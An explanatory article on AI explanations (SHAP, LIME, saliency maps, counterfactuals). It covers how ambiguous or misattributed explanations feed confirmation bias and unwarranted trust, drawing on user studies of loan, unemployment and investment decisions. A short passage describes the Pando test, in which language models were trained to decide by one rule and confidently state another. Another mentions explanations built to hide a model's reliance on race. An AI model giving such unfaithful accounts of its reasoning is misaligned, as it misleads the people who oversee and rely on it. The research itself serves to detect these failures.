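# Confirmation bias and misplaced trust from ambiguous or misattributed AI explanations

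## What is an AI explanation, and when does it give a reason to trust?

An AI explanation is an account of why an automated system produced a particular output. Demand for explanations grew as banks, hospitals and courts adopted machine-learning models whose calculations nobody can follow step by step. Some of the demand comes from law. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require lenders to give reasons when they turn down a loan. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops these accounts, commonly give another motive, which is to make people trust the systems they use.

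Whether a system deserves that trust is a separate question, and an explanation can mislead readers about it in two ways. An ambiguous explanation may seem to support what they already believed. The explanation may also be misattributed, meaning that it attributes a decision to acceptable features when the system relied on others, which leads readers to trust the system without good reason.

### One refusal, five explanations

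Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications from 0 to 1, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.5. One applicant earns £30,000 a year, started a new job eight months ago and has never missed a payment. The model gives her 0.38, so the bank refuses the loan. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, distinguish two questions she might ask: why the system denied her credit, and why she is not creditworthy. An explanation of the model answers only the first question, because the model may predict defaults well from features that do not affect repayment.

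A feature attribution gives each input feature a share of the credit for the score. If the average applicant scores 0.62, an attribution might assign −0.15 to income, −0.12 to the short time in the job and +0.03 to the clean payment record, which add up to the −0.24 gap between this applicant's score and the average. SHAP, a common method, computes the shares from Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. Another method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the bank's model near this application and uses the coefficients to determine the shares.

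A saliency map is a feature attribution for images and text, shown as highlighting. If the applicant had attached a letter, the map would shade the words that counted most. On a scanned payslip, it would shade pixels. The simplest version uses the gradient, shading each pixel according to how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly.

A counterfactual explanation states which change in the input would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) uses almost exactly this case, in which an applicant with £30,000 would have got the loan with £45,000. It defines a counterfactual as a statement that the model returned score p because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂ and so on, and would have returned p′ if those values had been v₁′, v₂′ and so on, with everything else constant. The ideal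 counterfactual changes as little as possible. It describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant without revealing the model's internal logic, which is part of its appeal to lenders. Several counterfactuals can hold at once, since three more years in the job might also have got the applicant the loan.

The bank could also build a surrogate, a simpler model that copies the first. The bank runs thousands of applications through the original model, records the decisions and fits a rule to them, such as "refuse anyone who earns under £35,000 and has been in the job for less than a year".

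Finally, a language model can explain a decision in its own words. It might write that the applicant's income is low for the amount requested, either in a letter to her or in a reasoning trace, the intermediate text it produces before its answer. The model can write this whether or not her income affected the decision. *Pando* (2026), a test of interpretability methods, trained some models to decide by one rule and state another that used none of the same input fields. As intended, these models gave confident but false reasons for their decisions.

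All five are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method or the model itself produces them after the fact, and they are not read directly from the model's workings. A bank that scored applicants with a short points table would not need a post-hoc explanation, because the table would already show how the bank reached each score. Post-hoc methods can succeed, but according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), there is no guarantee that they will, because standard training optimises a model for prediction alone.

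### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Three properties of an explanation are easy to confuse. One is fidelity, which is how often the explanation's predictions match those of the model it explains. If the surrogate rule agrees with the bank's model on 95 applications out of 100, its fidelity is 95%. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) objects that an explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a reader who cannot tell which cases it gets wrong has no firm reason to trust it in any of them.

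An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the decision. An explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful. Suppose the bank's model ignores income and relies on postcode. Because richer and poorer applicants tend to live in different districts, the rule about income still predicts nearly every decision. The applicant reads that an income of £30,000 was too low and asks for a raise, although a new postcode could change the model's decision and a higher income could not.

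In Rudin's own example, by contrast, the explanation may wrongly suggest that a model uses race. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which both correlate with race. The linear model would then match the scores but misdescribe how COMPAS calculates them. Correlated features can therefore make a model appear to use race when it doesn't, or hide that it does. *How do I fool you?* (2019) deliberately produces the second effect with a model for bail decisions.

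Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to the person who reads it. A letter that cites "employment stability" will convince most applicants, but Martens and colleagues use this phrase to illustrate an unfaithful explanation, from a model that doesn't use that feature. A faithful explanation can also be implausible. If the model had learned to mark down forms that arrive after midnight, a faithful report of this would strike the applicant as a mistake. An explanation can be faithful without having much fidelity. A short time in the job may have decided this refusal and yet be a poor guide to other decisions, such as those on applicants with large savings.

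Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying reasons to be the model's own. They argue that people's ratings of explanations measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls measuring that degree an open problem because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, and their indirect measures can lead to different conclusions across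 tasks and models.

### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people work with automated machinery, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as a loan officer signing a refusal that a model recommends. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An officer may trust the model but have no time to consult it, or doubt it but follow it because overriding it means more paperwork. In experiments, a questionnaire about confidence measures trust and a count of accepted recommendations measures reliance, and either can change without the other.

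Trust can be too high or too low. As examples of too much trust, Lee and See cite the pilots of an Airbus A320 who failed to take manual control even as the autopilot crashed the plane, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned. They also cite paper mills where operators trusted automated controllers too little and rejected them, losing much of the benefit of automation. If the bank officer trusts the AI too much, she accepts wrong recommendations, which is called overreliance. Too little trust leads her to override sound ones.

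Trust is warranted when it matches how sound the system is. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) adds the condition that the system's soundness must cause the trust. In the paper's example, a developer with a large budget may well build both a polished interface and an accurate model, so the two tend to go together. But if the user trusts the system because of the interface, making the model worse would not reduce that trust, so the trust is unwarranted even if the model is good. The paper proposes measuring trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

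### A test for explanations

An explanation gives a reason to trust a model only if the explanation would probably have looked different had the model been unsound.

"Sound" needs a definite meaning before anyone can apply this. Jacovi and Miller use "contract" for the particular thing a user trusts a model to do. A model can satisfy one contract while violating another, so an accurate model can still discriminate. In the loan case, "sound" means that the model decides on features a lender may properly use.

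Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much an explanation is worth. The loan officer starts with a 0.6 chance that the model is sound. She then sees an acceptable-looking explanation, one that mentions income and time in the job. Suppose such explanations appear 90% of the time with sound models and 90% of the time with unsound ones. The revised chance is

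(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6

and she has learned nothing. Now suppose unsound models yield an acceptable-looking explanation only 30% of the time:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.82

The ratio of 0.9 to 0.3, known as the likelihood ratio, multiplies the odds of soundness by three, from 1.5 to 4.5. The figures are invented, but they show that a method's explanations can raise confidence only if they could also have lowered it. In the favourable case, an explanation that looked bad would have cut the chance of soundness to about 0.18. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly requires any check on an explanation to be capable of refuting it.

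Some widely used methods fail to meet this standard. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, until none of the training was left. They also trained models on data with shuffled labels, so that there was no real pattern to learn. Two kinds of saliency map, the gradient and GradCAM, changed substantially. Two others, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same however far the researchers degraded the network. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model, so a map made from a photo of a bird can look like a bird even when the network cannot recognise one.

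The verdict on particular methods is open to dispute. Guided BackProp passed the sanity checks when *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested it on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. The paper still holds that nobody should explain a model with a method that is independent of it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the checks as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still give its user no useful information. The problem also affects newer tools than saliency maps. *Position* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into components that people can label, give plausible interpretations of models with random weights.

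An explanation can pass the test without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with the highlighting than without it, because highlighted punctuation looks like a worse explanation and appears only when the answer is wrong. But the highlighting would still misrepresent how the system reached its answer. An explanation can therefore give users good reason to accept an output without giving them any reason to believe the explanation itself.

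### How the two failures defeat the test

For this calculation, the officer needs to know how often sound models yield an acceptable-looking explanation and how often unsound ones do. People tend to neglect the second rate. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological research, defines the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs, expectations or a hypothesis in hand. Nickerson means a mostly unwitting process, unlike a lawyer deliberately building a case, and he reports that it appears even when people have no stake in the answer. In one classic experiment, participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and then proposed only further runs of even numbers. These all fit the true rule too, so they could not reveal that it was broader, for instance any three ascending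 numbers.

Nickerson describes part of confirmation bias in Bayesian terms. People often ask how probable the evidence is if their hypothesis is true, but not how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. A loan officer who does this reasons that a sound model's explanation would very likely include income, sees that this one does, and becomes more confident in the model. She doesn't ask how many unsound models would produce explanations that include income too.

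Ambiguous explanations make that omission easy, because the reader supplies the missing meaning. "Income: −0.15" does not show whether the model compared income with the size of the loan or used it as a stand-in for the applicant's neighbourhood. An officer who already trusts the model will read it as a sensible check on affordability, while a colleague who distrusts the model will see discrimination. In Rudin's example, the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on the same photograph of a dog. The maps show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them. If a believer would accept nearly any explanation, the likelihood ratio is close to one, but the believer's confidence still rises.

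A misattributed explanation names the wrong features, so its reader may reason correctly from a false premise. Say the bank's model relies on a prohibited feature, but the explanation method reports income instead. The officer assumes that explanations would expose 70% of unsound models, so she raises her confidence that the model is sound from 0.6 to 0.82. If the method actually makes 90% of unsound models look acceptable, she should have stayed at 0.6. The extra 0.22 is unwarranted trust, and reading the explanation more closely would not remove it.

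Explanations can also fail in other ways. Martens and colleagues (first released as a 2025 preprint) list seven causes of poor explanations, which can be unfaithful, irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, revealing (of private or proprietary information), unnecessary or cherry-picked. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) separate failures of the system from failures of the user's interpretation, which is close to the division between misattribution and ambiguity. They add that failures can overlap and amplify one another. For example, if a bank's model rejects an applicant because of their postcode but the refusal letter gives their "financial profile" as the reason, the explanation is both vague and false. A bank officer who is sure the model is fair will find nothing in the letter to change her mind.

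## Why can one decision be explained and read in several ways?

Two analysts can use the same popular method to explain the same loan refusal and give the applicant different reasons, without either making a mistake. The method does not fully specify what it measures, so an explanation can be ambiguous even before readers interpret it.

### How Shapley values divide the credit

The Shapley value, on which SHAP rests, divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Suppose the players join a team one at a time, and each one's contribution is the amount by which the payoff rises at that moment. This amount can depend on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. For N players, the share of player i is

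φᵢ = (1/N!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all N! orders, S is the set of players who join before i, and v(S) is the payoff that the set S earns without the others. No other rule divides the whole payoff and also meets three conditions. Players who always contribute equally get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and a player's shares in two games add up to the share in the combined game.

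To explain a prediction, SHAP treats the features as players in a game and the model's output as the payoff. But a model cannot score an application with half the fields missing, so SHAP needs a way to fill them in. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two. The interventional version fills the missing fields with values from the data, ignoring how they relate to the known ones. The conditional version uses values that tend to occur alongside the known ones.

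The choice matters when features are correlated. Take a model that outputs 10 times x₁. For this applicant x₁ is 1, and across all applicants it averages 0, so there are 10 points to explain. The data also contain a column x₂, an exact copy of x₁, which the model ignores. The average output for each set of known features is then:

| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
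| x₁ only | 10 | 10 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

In the interventional version, x₁ adds 10 whether it joins before or after x₂, and x₂ adds nothing, so their shares are 10 and 0. In the conditional version, knowing x₂ is as good as knowing x₁, so whichever feature joins first adds 10 and the other adds nothing. Each feature's share is the average over the two orders, which is 5.

Suppose the model also uses an independent feature z and outputs 10x₁ + 4z, where z equals 1 and averages 0. In a linear model, an independent feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, so z gets 4 in both versions. If x₁ has no copies, it gets 10 and ranks above z. In the conditional version, x₁ and one copy get 5 each, so both still rank above z. With two copies, each of the three columns gets 3.33 and z ranks first. With three copies, each column gets 2.5. The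 model's output is the same in every case because the analyst has only added columns that the model ignores.

Both versions have defenders. Suppose x₂ records ethnicity and x₁ is a neighbourhood score that tracks it perfectly. The conditional version gives ethnicity a share of 5, which could alert an auditor that the neighbourhood score works as a proxy. Critics find it paradoxical to credit a feature the model never uses. The interventional version gives ethnicity 0, which correctly describes the formula but would reassure an auditor who wanted to know whether the model treats ethnic groups differently. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of one model can produce different figures simply because one counts a duplicate as a separate feature.

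Another drawback of the interventional version is that it creates applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years in the job. Such cases were not in the model's training data, yet its output for them affects the explanation. Readers also can't tell which version they have from the name "SHAP". SHAP is defined using the conditional version, but KernelSHAP, one of the algorithms that compute it, assumes that features are independent and so in effect estimates the interventional version.

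Even when features are independent and the two versions coincide, very different models can produce the same shares. If two features that each average 0 get 2.5 apiece, the model may have added two contributions of 2.5, or it may have multiplied 10 by 0.5. Kumar and colleagues show that Shapley values always split a product of such features evenly, however unequal their sizes. Someone who wants to know the output if one feature fell to zero needs to know which model it is, because the sum would be 2.5 and the product would be 0.

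*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes a stronger objection. It calls a feature relevant if it appears in at least one rule that guarantees the output and contains no unnecessary conditions. It then proves that, for yes-or-no functions of any number of variables, irrelevant features can get higher Shapley values than relevant ones. It warns that this can lead people to look at the wrong causes of a prediction.

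How damaging the proof is depends on what the reader wanted to know. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor or a high income, and an applicant has a guarantor but a low income. The guarantor alone secures approval, so her income is irrelevant in the paper's sense. If half of all applicants have a guarantor and half, independently, have a high income, the bank approves 75% of them. Shapley values divide the 0.25 difference between that average and her certain approval into +0.375 for the guarantor and −0.125 for the low income. The negative value makes sense if the reader wanted to know what made approval more or less likely, but it is misleading if they wanted to know what secured it.

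### How often explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how much explanations of the same prediction disagree, using defendants' COMPAS records, German credit applications, news articles and photographs. They compared six feature attribution methods. LIME and KernelSHAP alter the input and record how the output changes, while the other four use gradients. One measure, feature agreement, is the share of top-ranked features that two explanations have in common, so two lists of five that share four features score 0.8. Rank agreement also requires the shared features to be in the same positions.

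On the news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The COMPAS data have only seven features, but for a neural network trained on them, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored whole regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that scored pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

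Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. For the model 10x₁, the plain gradient is 10 for every applicant, because the output always rises ten times as fast as x₁. Gradient×Input multiplies the gradient by the applicant's own value, so an applicant whose x₁ is 0 gets 0. The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to x₁, while the product measures how much x₁ contributed to the score. On the COMPAS data, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs did not agree.

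Users rarely have a principled way to choose between explanations that disagree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 said they had often encountered such disagreements. One recalled two explanations of the same loan denial. Bankruptcy was a factor in favour of denial in the first and against it in the second, and the data scientist would trust the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second. The model and its prediction were the same, so this person's trust depended on which explanation method was used.

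In a separate exercise, 25 researchers and engineers compared pairs of explanations for predictions about COMPAS defendants and chose which to rely on. About a third of their reasons (32%) were that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and another third concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published. Choosing by intuition defeats the purpose of using explanations to test a model. An officer who runs several methods and keeps the result that looks right will nearly always find an explanation that looks acceptable, whether or not the model is sound. She can do this in good faith, but a dishonest lender could do it deliberately.

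The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. This figure is based on only the 14 participants who had encountered the problem in their own work, 12 of whom gave such responses. The interviews and measurements are better evidence that the problem is common.

In fieldwork by Passi and Jackson, which Kumar and colleagues cite, managers at a company judged a new model useful because some of its highly weighted features matched their business intuitions. When other features looked odd, a data scientist reminded them that models use "a lot of complex math" and can reveal things people don't know, and the odd features did not count against the model.

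The text and image models in the 2022 comparison were small by current standards, but the problem persists. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a recent review, lists unstable explanations and inconsistent methods among the obstacles to clinical use. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree on them more often. Users would then see fewer conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. The paper recommends using explanations only alongside other checks.

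### What a saliency map leaves out

A saliency map does not show what the model detected in the highlighted area, as in Rudin's husky example. Suppose a model classifies a mole in a photograph as cancerous, and the map highlights the mole. A dermatologist who notices the mole's ragged border may assume that the model responded to the border. But the map would look much the same if the model had responded to the mole's colour or to a line of surgical ink around it.

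In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images and found that the maps helped most when people needed to know a location. In one study, maps did not help people estimate the age of a face. Müller suggests that participants already knew where to look but had trouble converting wrinkles into years. Chess players do need to know which squares to consider, and in a study of experienced players, one kind of map improved their choice of moves, although two other kinds made it worse. In another study, participants could not always tell from the maps whether a model had used the content of a picture or a caption printed on it.

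Across the 47 studies that compared saliency maps with no explanation, 55% found some benefit, 30% found some harm and 70% found no effect in at least one comparison. These figures total more than 100% because many studies reported more than one result. The benefits were most consistent when people were looking for faults or biases in a model. A map that highlights the caption, the background or a hospital's label is useful even if the exact cue is unclear, because nothing in that area should have affected the decision. Highlighting in the right area is much weaker evidence, because the model may have used the wrong thing within it.

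This bears on a wider dispute in medicine about explainable AI. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, are sceptical that explanations will win health workers' trust and make AI decisions transparent. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an article about a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit systems for flaws and biases, which fits Müller's results. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, revisit the criticisms of explainable AI and still hold that medicine needs it.

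### Facts about the model and facts about the world

Explanations in words and numbers are also easy to misread as facts about the world. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) ran a field experiment at a public employment agency. In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, they describe a model that predicts long-term unemployment. Its explanation might show that being 56 or older raised a jobseeker's risk score. A counsellor can easily conclude from this that being 56 or older makes people more likely to stay out of work. That may be true, but the explanation doesn't establish it, because it describes only how the model calculated the score.

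A model can use a feature to predict an outcome that the feature does not cause. Older jobseekers in the training data might have stayed unemployed because they lived in towns where a factory had closed, not because of their age. The model might also have picked up a chance pattern. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may read medical explanations as causal when they rest on correlations, including accidental ones.

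A small share can also mislead. Wan and colleagues note that including several features that depend on a protected attribute can push that attribute down the ranking. If the agency's model also used years since leaving school and pension entitlement, age might drop off a list of the top six features. The counsellor might then conclude that age hardly matters to either the model or employers.

The word "raised" also implies a comparison, which in SHAP is with the model's average output. That average may not correspond to any real person. A positive share also does not mean that more of the feature would raise the score further. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a model that outputs 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0, and someone with x = 1 scores 2, so the Shapley value of x is +2. That person might see this and try to increase x,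 but 2 is the model's highest possible score, and any change in x would lower the score.

### How researchers read maps of game-playing agents

Specialists also add meaning to explanations. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how other researchers used saliency maps to explain agents that learn to play Atari video games by trial and error. Of 90 papers, 11 drew conclusions from the maps, making 46 claims in all. In every claim, the researchers took the highlighted area to be what the agent was focusing on. Forty of the claims also explained the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could prove this wrong.

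The researchers tested three interpretations by changing the state of the game and drawing the maps again. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and it helps to open a tunnel so that the ball can reach the top layers. Maps of a trained agent highlighted the area around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for it. If so, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, but it weakened when they moved the bricks left and strengthened when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

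The other tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the agent's own character. This could mean that the agent used the score to find its way around the board. The researchers froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned fewer points, especially when the numbers changed erratically, so the display affected its play. But the highlighting on the score hardly changed. Correlations between the change in points and the change in highlighting ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

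Enemies in Amidar also seemed to light up as they approached the player, as if the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats, but measurements over 1,000 frames did not support this. The correlations between distance and highlighting were weak and differed in direction from one enemy to another. When the researchers moved enemies closer or farther away, all the correlations were between -0.07 and 0.07.

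These tests cover one type of agent in two games, and the researchers chose the interpretations, so the results do not show how many of the 46 published claims were false. They do show that a natural reading of a saliency map can fail when tested. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to generate hypotheses. Each hypothesis should state which objects are salient, what the agent has learned about them and what behaviour should result, so that an experiment can contradict it.

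### How people judge a highlighted word

Atrey's researchers saw the highlighting correctly but explained it wrongly. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people even judge the strength of the highlighting accurately. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short English review sentences, with each word shaded in red to indicate its importance to a model that classified sentiment. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model. The team had assigned the shades at random, so a word's shade was the only information about its importance, and its length or meaning should have made no difference.

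The 7,500 ratings depended mainly on the shade. Its F statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from the noise, was 729, while no other property had one above 4.5. Several of the smaller effects were still statistically significant. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The researchers suspect that they rose at first because longer words make larger patches of colour. Ratings also drifted upwards during the session and were lower in longer sentences. The rating for a given shade also depended on how it ranked against the other shades in the sentence.

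One of the distortions came from the participants' own opinions. They gave higher ratings to words with strongly positive or negative meanings, which suggests that they partly reported what would have mattered to them. One participant could not see why a full stop shown in red would be important and gave it only a 3.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task. Word length, sentence length and time in the session again affected the ratings. Capital letters and a word's position in the sentence affected them only in this study. Words entirely in capitals gained 1.91 (standard error 0.96) over lower-case words, and words with a capital first letter gained 0.41 (0.12), measured on the statistical model's underlying scale, which differs from the 1-to-7 scale. A third study collected 9,000 ratings from 60 people and used real attributions from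 Integrated Gradients instead of random shades. Word length was the only irrelevant property that influenced ratings in all three studies.

The third study also tested two remedies. One was a bar chart above the sentence, which gave every word the same space regardless of its length. This almost completely removed the effect of word length. The other remedy used the first study's results to correct the colours, lightening words that people would probably overrate and darkening those they would probably underrate. This removed the drift over the session but introduced a different, equally distorting effect of word length. Most of the other distortions persisted under both displays. Schuff and colleagues suspect that distortions caused by people's beliefs vary more between individuals, so a display that corrected for them would have to adapt to each reader.

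## Do explanations strengthen what people already believe?

In Schuff's experiments, people's own opinions affected how important they thought a highlighted word was. Explanations may in turn make people surer of what they already thought. When an AI explains a recommendation, people can judge the answer and the reasons separately. For example, a job counsellor may agree that a client is likely to stay unemployed but think the model has picked the wrong cause. Few experiments vary the answer and the reasons separately, so a finding about one can easily be mistaken for a finding about the other.

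### A field experiment with job counsellors

Wan and colleagues ran their experiment at the employment agency from October 2019 to June 2020. When someone registered as unemployed, a counsellor saw a model's rating of the person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. The counsellor then kept the rating or replaced it, and stated her confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5. At three of the six job centres, counsellors also saw the six features that had influenced the model's rating most, according to SHAP. High ratings came with the six features that had raised the predicted risk most, low ratings with the six that had lowered it most, and medium ratings with three of each.

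The researchers wanted to know whether counsellors became more confident when these features matched their own beliefs about unemployment. They inferred those beliefs from the counsellors' decisions rather than asking about them. They fitted a statistical model that predicted counsellors' final ratings from the facts about each jobseeker, and increased a penalty on the use of features until only seven remained. The seven included age, previous long-term unemployment and receipt of a social integration subsidy. The researchers treated these seven as the causes that counsellors considered important, and counted how many appeared among each jobseeker's six SHAP features.

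Counsellors may find some cases easier than others whatever the screen shows. To account for this, the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. At the centres that displayed SHAP, they subtracted average confidence in cases with no matches from average confidence in cases with four or more. They did the same at the other centres, where the features matched just as often but nobody saw them, and subtracted the second result from the first. If the two groups of centres would otherwise have followed the same pattern, the remainder is the effect of seeing the matches.

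That remainder was 0.284 points. It fell to 0.078 when the comparison cases had at most one match, and to 0.028 when they had at most two. The published regression also gives the four averages behind the largest figure:

| Matching features | SHAP shown | SHAP not shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.63 | 3.88 | −0.25 |
| Four or more | 3.77 | 3.73 | +0.03 |

Counsellors who saw familiar reasons were about as confident as colleagues who saw no reasons, while those who saw only unfamiliar reasons were less confident. Most of the effect therefore comes from cases in which none of the reasons were familiar. Wan and colleagues attribute the lower confidence to greater uncertainty. Their headline finding is confirmation bias, which suggests that agreement raises confidence, but it hardly did so in this comparison.

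A boost in confidence does appear in their second analysis, which looked at counsellors who overruled the model. The researchers identified features that tended to make counsellors raise the model's rating, such as being a citizen of a non-EU country or having only a ninth-grade education. When a counsellor raised a rating and at least two of these features were among the SHAP features, her confidence averaged 3.79, compared with 3.61 at centres without SHAP. The full difference-in-differences was 0.265 for raised ratings and 0.099 for lowered ones. The explanations seem to have made these counsellors more confident in overruling the model.

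### How much the counsellors' confidence proves

These results are less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. The researchers assigned whole centres to display SHAP, but they calculated significance as if every decision were an independent trial. Decisions at the same centre are not independent, because they share a local job market, clientele and colleagues. The paper reports the 0.284 as significant at the 0.01 level. But there are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so a one-sided test that reshuffled the centres could not have given a p-value below 0.05, even if the actual choice had produced the largest effect of all 20.

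Wan and colleagues reply that the effect grew as the contrast in matches grew, a pattern that ordinary differences between centres would be unlikely to produce. They also found no significant differences between the two groups of counsellors in age, education, tenure or gender, although the number of candidates per month did differ. This makes their interpretation more plausible, but with only six centres, a single centre with an unusual clientele could account for many of the cases in which nothing matched.

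The inferred beliefs are also doubtful. Counsellors gave their final ratings after seeing the algorithm's, so a statistical model of those ratings partly describes the algorithm. The researchers acknowledge this but assume that the result is close to purely human judgement. If counsellors usually kept the algorithm's rating, the seven features may be the ones that the algorithm relied on most. A list with none of those features would then be unusual, and counsellors may have lost confidence because the reasons were rare rather than because the list contradicted their beliefs. The researchers also used the same seven features for every counsellor, whatever she believed.

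The analysis did not check whether the jobseekers actually stayed unemployed, so it cannot show whether the counsellors at 3.77 were overconfident or those at 3.63 underconfident. Wan and colleagues worry that a counsellor with two clients at equally high risk might give scarce help to the one whose rating she feels surer about. That would be unfair if she felt surer only because the reasons were familiar, but the experiment did not measure how counsellors allocated help.

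### What people learn from explanations

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) measured people's beliefs before and after they saw explanations. In the first study, 607 laypeople played an investment game. An investor decides whether to lend 10 units of money to a borrower, who can either keep everything or repay her so that she ends up with 20. The borrowers were real people who had already decided whether to repay, and investors saw ten of each borrower's traits, such as patience and competitiveness.

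Participants first made ten investment decisions without help. They then made 20 more with a model's prediction of whether each borrower would repay, and one group also saw LIME explanations, which used coloured bars to show how much each trait contributed to the prediction. Finally, everyone decided about the first ten borrowers again without help. Nobody received feedback during the game. The researchers inferred beliefs from how strongly each trait affected people's willingness to invest.

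Participants initially gave the most weight to agreeableness, which according to LIME hardly affected the model's predictions. They gave it 45% less weight while the explanations were visible, but returned to their original view once the explanations were gone. They also initially believed that competitive borrowers were less likely to repay and patient ones more likely. LIME's explanations matched both beliefs, and their effect on how participants weighted these traits lasted. In the final round, the explanations had increased the weight on competitiveness by 149% and on patience by 59%. Predictions without explanations had no significant lasting effect.

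People seem to have kept the lessons they agreed with and dropped the one they didn't. But LIME also rated competitiveness and patience as the most important traits, so people may have remembered them simply because their bars were longer.

The second study separated the two possibilities better. In it, 153 German property experts estimated the price per square metre of flats that differed only in city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether they had a balcony, and the district's share of Green voters. The experts first used sliders to set how many euros each attribute added or subtracted, and stated how confident they were. They then priced eight flats without help, with a model's predicted price, or with the prediction and its SHAP values in euros, and set the sliders again. On average, experts who saw SHAP values changed their settings by €299, compared with €165 for those who saw only predictions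 and €166 for those without help.

Bauer and colleagues found that experts' later beliefs followed the SHAP values more closely when the explanation confirmed their earlier belief. They counted an explanation as confirming if it had the same sign as the earlier belief, for example, if both gave a balcony a positive effect on the price. For every additional €100 in a SHAP value, the later belief was about €30 higher if the explanation conflicted with the earlier one and €47 higher if it confirmed it. For beliefs that experts held with high confidence, the increase was €15 with conflicting explanations and €45 with confirming ones. For less confident beliefs, it was €34 and €45, a difference that was not statistically significant.

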